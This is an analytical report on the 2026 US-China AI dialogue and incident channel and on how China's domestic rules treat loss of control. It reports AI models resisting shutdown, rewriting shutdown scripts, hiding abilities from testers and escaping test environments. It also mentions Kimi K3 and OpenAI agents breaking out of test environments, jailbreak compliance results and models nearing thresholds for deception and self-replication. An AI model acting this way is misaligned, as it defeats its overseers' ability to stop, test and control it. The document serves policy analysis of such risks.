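Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The week before, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at a bank's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He described this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Japan's Nikkei newspaper had reported that the Americans also meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their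 own), and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc called the controls the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Their exclusion matters more because trade officials led the discussions and could easily have exchanged an alert system for easier chip licences. Li said afterwards only that the talks had been "not bad". China's official account listed AI among the subjects without mentioning the American proposal, but within a week Beijing had agreed to a channel for incidents.

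Trump and Xi described their aims differently on 24 September. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China shared this position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) called these remarks the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

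China then published an account of the private talks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in this account, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that he wanted more cooperation. The White House had not published an account by the next morning. Trump's claim that Xi supported leaving AI alone and Beijing's claim that Trump supported cooperating on it are both weaker evidence than what each leader said about his own views.

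### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council issued its list of outcomes the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the passages on AI from both documents.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
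| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together and then changed the name of the technology. Both governments therefore confirmed a dialogue and an incident channel.

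The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but China did not confirm the name. China kept "AI" in its English text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also used "AI" throughout. Beijing may have accepted the term for American documents only, or the White House may have overstated what Xi agreed to.

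The term "super intelligence" can mislead readers about the subject of the talks. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and many fear that people could not control one, but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may therefore focus on fraud or cyberattacks, and its name does not show that either government has agreed to discuss losing control of a system smarter than people.

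Foreign minister Wang Yi described a somewhat broader agreement. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the passage that both governments published in nearly the same words, they promised only to exchange views.

American officials also wanted to limit what the agreement might lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Chinese officials, by contrast, publicly called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China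 says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What an incident channel could do

If an AI agent built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and began to break into American hospital networks, officials in Washington could mistake this for an attack by the Chinese army and retaliate. A quick warning from Beijing would make that mistake less likely and help American engineers stop the agent. A warning from Washington would help China in the same way if an American model escaped.

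The channel is meant to give Washington the kind of early warning that Xi had called for in July, when he did not say who should receive it. Chinese officials have announced no similar arrangement for WAICO's members.

The two governments have not settled how the channel would work. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

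Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Those governments launched their own missiles and could know when they had done so, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a private company that does not notice it or hides it from its own government. To warn Washington of an accident in a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would first have to learn of it, and the warning would reveal the company's failure and something about its model's capabilities.

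China's use of earlier channels gives some reason to doubt that it will use this one. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Washington will learn more from whether China uses the channel after the first serious accident in a Chinese laboratory than it learned from China's agreement to set it up.

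The two armed forces agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on detail. In the same article, Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, argued that working-level contacts could make stability last longer than friendship between two leaders. This is plausible for AI, because officials who already know each other can ask about a strange cyberattack without waiting for a summit.

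### Bessent's plans for testing

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by late October officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting. Describing the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models" before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

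An exchange of testing practice would be the most practical step so far. If laboratories in both countries tested for the same dangers in similar ways, each government could better judge how far to trust the other's assurances. The exchange would still require less of China than the outside evaluations that ministers endorsed in Seoul in 2024, because China could explain its methods without letting foreigners test Chinese models or see any results.

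Such an exchange carries some risk for both countries, because a detailed test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons shows what useful help would look like. It might also reveal how far a laboratory has progressed. Officials could reduce these risks by discussing test design and keeping the questions and scores secret, but the exchange would then be less informative.

Bessent was stating an American expectation. Chinese officials had confirmed the dialogue, but not this agenda for it.

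### The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had extended its chip controls to overseas data centres. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This wording was slightly firmer than the Chinese account of September, in which the two sides "can" continue their dialogue.

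EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two leaders' statements are compatible, although headlines presented them as opponents. Xi was asking Trump for coordination between their two governments, while Trump was rejecting rules for all governments. The two leaders disagree over whether coordination should ever lead to limits on developers, and neither publicly proposed a specific limit.

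BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported Trump as saying that they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, and that both had a strong interest in it. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on guardrails, and Trump had resisted new ones in September. The phrase is only a press report until one of the governments explains what the guardrails are.

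The most important claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent the next day, in another interview with CNBC. AsiaOne quoted him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a single target, which China's 2022 proposal mostly would not. A rule limited to starting a major operation would hardly constrain anyone, since generals already don't want software to start a war. The weaker reading is more likely because two of Bessent's three versions contain the word "major".

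China had called for human control of weapons since 2021 and could easily accept the weaker rule, but Xinhua did not mention military AI in its account of the meeting. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

| Claim | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments |
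| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | White House only |
| Joint prevention of misuse and abuse | Wang Yi |
| Exchange of practice on testing models before release | Bessent, as an expectation |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report |

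Neither government appears to have announced a result from the dialogue by early December, although both had scheduled the next exchange for November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If they do, the technical discussion of testing has probably not begun. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

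### Chip controls and the language of the initiatives

In their published accounts of the September and November talks, Chinese officials did not mention the GSI, the GAIGI or the common security formula in connection with AI, but they used some of the GAIGI's language. According to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi asked Trump in September to maintain human control, take a "people-centered approach" and use AI for good, all of which are principles in the GAIGI.

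Wang Yi described the wider relationship in terms that resemble the GSI's commitments on sovereignty and legitimate security concerns. He said "respect" between the two countries included respect for sovereignty, for each other's political system and for the other side's "core interests and major concerns". China evidently wants Washington to accept these principles in general, but it did not attach them to the AI dialogue.

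The GAIGI's complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures were also missing. The nearest equivalent was Xi's remark that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". A listener could take that as criticism of the chip controls, but it is far milder than what Chinese diplomats said in Geneva. In Shenzhen, Xi asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, separately from his remarks on AI.

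Safety cooperation does not depend on easier access to chips in any of these accounts. China agreed to the dialogue and the channel after American officials had taken chips off the agenda, and Xi repeated his request for safety coordination three days after the new controls. China pursued the safety talks while protesting against the controls, which shows that it will cooperate while they are in place.

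Any conclusion here is tentative, because published accounts leave out most of what leaders say in private. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. China may also have kept quiet for tactical reasons. If CSIS was right that Beijing hoped to prevent new controls, a friendly conversation about safety was a sensible way to try. Washington imposed new controls anyway, and Xi did not withdraw from the talks in response. But the trade truce still needed extending, so he had other reasons to avoid a quarrel.

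### Three explanations of China's interest

China may be interested in these talks because it fears losing control of AI, wants to slow the United States while China is behind, or wants to be recognized as an equal. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations about how China will act.

| Explanation | What China should ask for | How China should treat the chip controls |
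|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | Precise duties for both countries, including reports of their own accidents | Keep talking about safety whether or not they stand |
| Slowing the leader | Limits on the most capable models, which would bind American companies first | Offer safety cooperation in return for chips |
| Status as an equal | Summits, joint announcements and language that ranks the two countries together | Keep the quarrel out of the leaders' statements |

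Fear of losing control of AI explains why China agreed to talks that could not bring it any chips, and why Xi raised human control in both Washington and Shenzhen even though Trump was plainly reluctant to hear about regulation. But the known practical proposals came from the United States, which weakens this explanation. Bessent suggested the alerts and described the exchange on testing, and no Chinese official has publicly offered a definition of an incident or a list of dangers to test for.

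China might also fear American AI more than runaway AI. If it expects American models to find weaknesses in its power grid, it has good reason to want a channel to the United States, even if it thinks runaway AI is fiction. That fear would make China want to hear about American accidents but not necessarily report its own.

Bessent's view that China agreed to talks because the United States leads in AI is consistent with a Chinese wish to slow the United States down. So are China's earlier requests for restraint by major military powers and leading technology companies, which would have constrained Americans most. However, the Chinese accounts from 2026 contain no request for a pause, a ceiling on computing power or any other limit on American models. Xi may have left such requests out because Trump had already refused them, so their absence is only modest evidence against this motive.

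China's concern could be sincere even if the country is behind. The trailing country can speak honestly about danger more easily because it gives up less than the leader by being cautious. A better test will come if Chinese companies catch up, because a government that feared losing control of AI would still want safety limits once it no longer needed to slow its rival.

China's search for status is the explanation that best fits the published record. Xi described the two countries as "both major countries in AI", and their new relationship rests on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Bessent called them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". China gained this recognition from announcements that committed it to little. A government that wants to be treated as an equal also has reason to keep its own name for the technology instead of adopting the other side's slogan.

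However, the more Beijing settles with Washington alone, the less convincing WAICO's other members will find Li Qiang's warning about AI controlled by a few countries.

The three explanations are hard to separate because the talks have required so little that China has not had to choose between a safety measure and its other interests. American officials are partly responsible, because Trump resisted guardrails and Kratsios ruled out global governance before the dialogue had properly started. China would face that choice if the United States offered to let Chinese experts test American models in return for the same access in China, or if a Chinese laboratory had a serious accident that the Americans had not yet detected.

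## How China's own AI safety rules treat loss of control

China can regulate its own AI companies without any other government's consent. It can blame other delegations for a weak summit text, or Trump for limited results in the talks with Washington, but neither excuse applies to its domestic rules. If Chinese leaders fear that people could lose control of AI, their requirements for Chinese developers should reflect that fear.

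Chinese regulators may care about loss of control even if they do not act on it at home. They may not know how to test for the danger, or may be unwilling to slow Chinese companies while American ones advance. But China regulates other aspects of AI strictly, so we can compare how officials treat a model that escapes human control with how they treat a chatbot that insults the Communist Party.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

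The main official document on severe AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body guided by the Cyberspace Administration, wrote it, published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. TC260 wrote the first version to implement the GAIGI, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gave the same purpose for the series.

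In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported. It also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning power, but did not specify the level.

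The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to a later commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The GAIGI contains nothing this specific about loss of control.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version also discussed weapons in more depth, including the "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" needed to make them. Here "loss of control" refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge, not to AI escaping human control, so counting how often the phrase appears would exaggerate Chinese concern about runaway AI. Carnegie considered the proposed countermeasures weak.

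TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moved from predictions to cases. It cited industry reports of models refusing users' instructions to stop, rewriting or disabling shutdown scripts, hiding their abilities from testers, and breaking out of test environments into real systems. It also said that AI had begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement will exceed their control.

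These passages are at least as specific as the Bletchley Declaration. TC260's priorities are less clear. It repeats the common security formula and gives development and security equal weight, but then calls innovation the "first priority". It wants research towards shared norms on catastrophic risk, which suggests it does not think such norms exist yet.

TC260 also lists export controls as a safety risk. In the same chapter as the models that resist shutdown, it accuses "individual countries" of maliciously cutting the AI supply chain through unilateral coercive measures. Developers can't change American trade policy, and the complaint belongs in technical guidance only because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both accidents and hostile acts.

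No agency can punish a company merely for ignoring the framework. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 version as non-binding guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "toolbox". The 2026 version grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. This grading helps developers classify a product but does not require anyone to withhold it.

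### Emergency planning, legislation and AI agents

Official plans with more authority also mention AI, though in less detail. The State Council's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide that sorts AI incidents by type and into four levels of severity. The guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. China also added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The law is binding, but Concordia AI found that the amendment created no new duties for AI developers.

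China took its most practical step on human control in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times mentions no required test for agents and no penalty. It reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require them.

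China appears to have had no binding rule specifically for frontier models by early December 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Officials are also planning standards to cover AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but reports in November gave no timetable. A state-led safety benchmark for large models is further along, but Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) described its focus as data leaks and hallucinations.

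Binding rules on severe risk are possible, though they are new outside China too. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It has been in force since January 2026 and carries fines of up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

### The rules China enforces most firmly

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* traces China's first dedicated AI regulation, on recommendation algorithms, to a fear that algorithms could manipulate public opinion. Since August 2023, companies have also had to complete an *anquan* assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people.

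TC260's February 2024 requirements for that assessment include numerical pass marks. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Unacceptable content includes incitement to subvert state power. In the same document, TC260 advises caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but sets no pass mark for these.

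The Cyberspace Administration actively enforces the content rules. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. *China TMT*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, reported that enforcement intensified late that year. Mills reported that in 2026 the regulator penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated material.

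China keeps adding rules on AI content. A 2026 measure restricts AI companions and bans virtual partners for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Conventus Law reports that a draft cyberbullying law, which the Cyberspace Administration released in July, would require companies to monitor AI content.

China's research ethics rules address both political control and technical safety. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* says the rules single out models able to mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness", and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that put safety or health at risk. The second category gives officials some control over systems that act without people, but it depends on where a system will be used rather than whether it might escape human control.

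| Measure | Binding? | Who applies it | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | No | Developers, voluntarily | Risk grades |
| Emergency response guide, 2025 | No | Companies, voluntarily | Four levels of incident severity |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, 2026 | Yes, but no new duties for developers | Cyberspace Administration | None for AI |
| Guidelines on AI agents, 2026 | Official guidance | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | None reported |
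| Generative AI filing, since 2023 | Yes | Cyberspace Administration | Pass marks for content |

A chatbot that repeats banned political views and one that resists shutdown are both failures of *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". But only the test for banned political views has a pass mark, and failing it can keep a chatbot off the market. This priority follows the holistic national security doctrine, which puts political security first.

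China could use the same filing system for severe risks. Compliance Week argues that the system already gives Beijing a checkpoint before release, and that Beijing will extend it when a Chinese model becomes dangerous enough. That is plausible, but the filing rules do not cover models that a company builds and does not release to the public, so a model that copied itself out of a laboratory during training would do so before reaching the checkpoint.

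Regulators have a fair excuse for part of the gap, because it is easier to check whether a chatbot refuses a question about Tiananmen than whether a model is hiding its abilities. This excuse has weakened since Chinese researchers started designing tests for hidden abilities.

### The safety association and voluntary commitments

Most Chinese work on severe risk takes place outside the binding rules. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes, presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how prominent experts built the institution themselves. CnAISDA represents China in discussions abroad, but it has no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

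In July 2025, the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Geopolitechs reported that China's planned world AI organisation, WAICO, was expected to replace the association as the main vehicle for international work, and TC260's 2026 framework names WAICO as a platform for safety cooperation.

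In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments on matters such as safety teams and testing models before release. An expanded version in July 2025 added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. The commitments are still voluntary, but ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the state research institute behind that version planned to promote compliance through disclosure and testing.

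The strictest Chinese text on loss of control is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. In a companion study, the laboratory's researchers tested models for seven dangers, including cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

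A red line that stops development would require China to give something up, if the government adopted it. The proposal at least has a route to adoption, because Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and asked members at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou also suggested that countries recognise one another's evaluation results. Foreign governments would then have to trust Chinese tests, and Chinese companies would have to publish enough for others to judge the tests.

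### What tests of Chinese models found

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published test results for DeepSeek's R1-0528. Under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. An American agency has an interest in making Chinese AI look unsafe, but outsiders can check the finding because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

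The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, graded eight companies that December on their safety practices, including what they disclose. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. No company scored above a C+.

Chinese tests have also found poor safeguards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a study by a state-affiliated think tank, which found that most coding models lacked protection against use in cyberattacks. In May 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring, listed in *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". Its risk indices had risen severalfold by August.

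These abilities grew quickly in 2026. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to those of American models. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. That month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American systems have done similar things. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which then used a Chinese open model to analyse the intrusion.

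Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave up some commercial advantage by waiting, and no known rule required it to wait. The 2026 framework acknowledges the risks of open weights, but China does not require a model to pass a test for dangerous abilities before its weights are openly released.

### How far severe risk has entered policy

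The case that addressing severe risk has become official policy is stronger than it was in 2023. TC260 has described loss of control in three successive frameworks, and Xi has spoken of it in public. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi had also raised it at a January 2026 Politburo meeting on future technologies in general. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said safety was much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind".

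One reason for doubt is that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, while the binding rules concentrated on content, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Contributors to DigiChina's forum thought it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned goals in AI systems. The state-affiliated think tank whose tests Concordia AI reported also rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

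Beijing's reactions in September 2026 fit both assessments. When American AI executives called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The same month, TC260 published its account of models that resist shutdown. These positions are compatible if Beijing accepts that the danger is real but will not slow down at the request of its American competitors.

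Chinese officials also worry about other AI risks. The day before TC260 released its framework, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. Regulators have concentrated enforcement on what AI shows the public, which supports that view.

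Pressure for safety may now also come from the industry. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argued in December that Chinese AI companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

### Diplomatic phrases and their counterparts at home

China's diplomatic language has working counterparts at home mainly where it concerns information and data.

| Phrase or request abroad | Counterpart in China | Force |
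|---|---|---|
| Prevent disinformation and protect personal data | Content filing, labelling rules, data protection law | Binding and enforced |
| Test AI according to risk | Content tests; risk grades in the framework | Binding for content, voluntary for severe risk |
| Keep AI "always" under human control | Guidelines on agents; ethics review of some autonomous systems | Partial |
| Early warning and emergency response | National emergency plan; incident guide | Partial |
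| Keep AI from terrorists | Framework's advice on weapons knowledge; company commitments | Mostly voluntary |
| Do not seek security at others' expense | No specific AI rule | None |

Early warning matters most for the new incident channel with Washington. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This rule would probably cover a model that broke into a hospital's computers. It is much less likely to cover a model that deceived its testers or disabled its shutdown script without leaving the laboratory, even though TC260 treats both as signs that people may be losing control.
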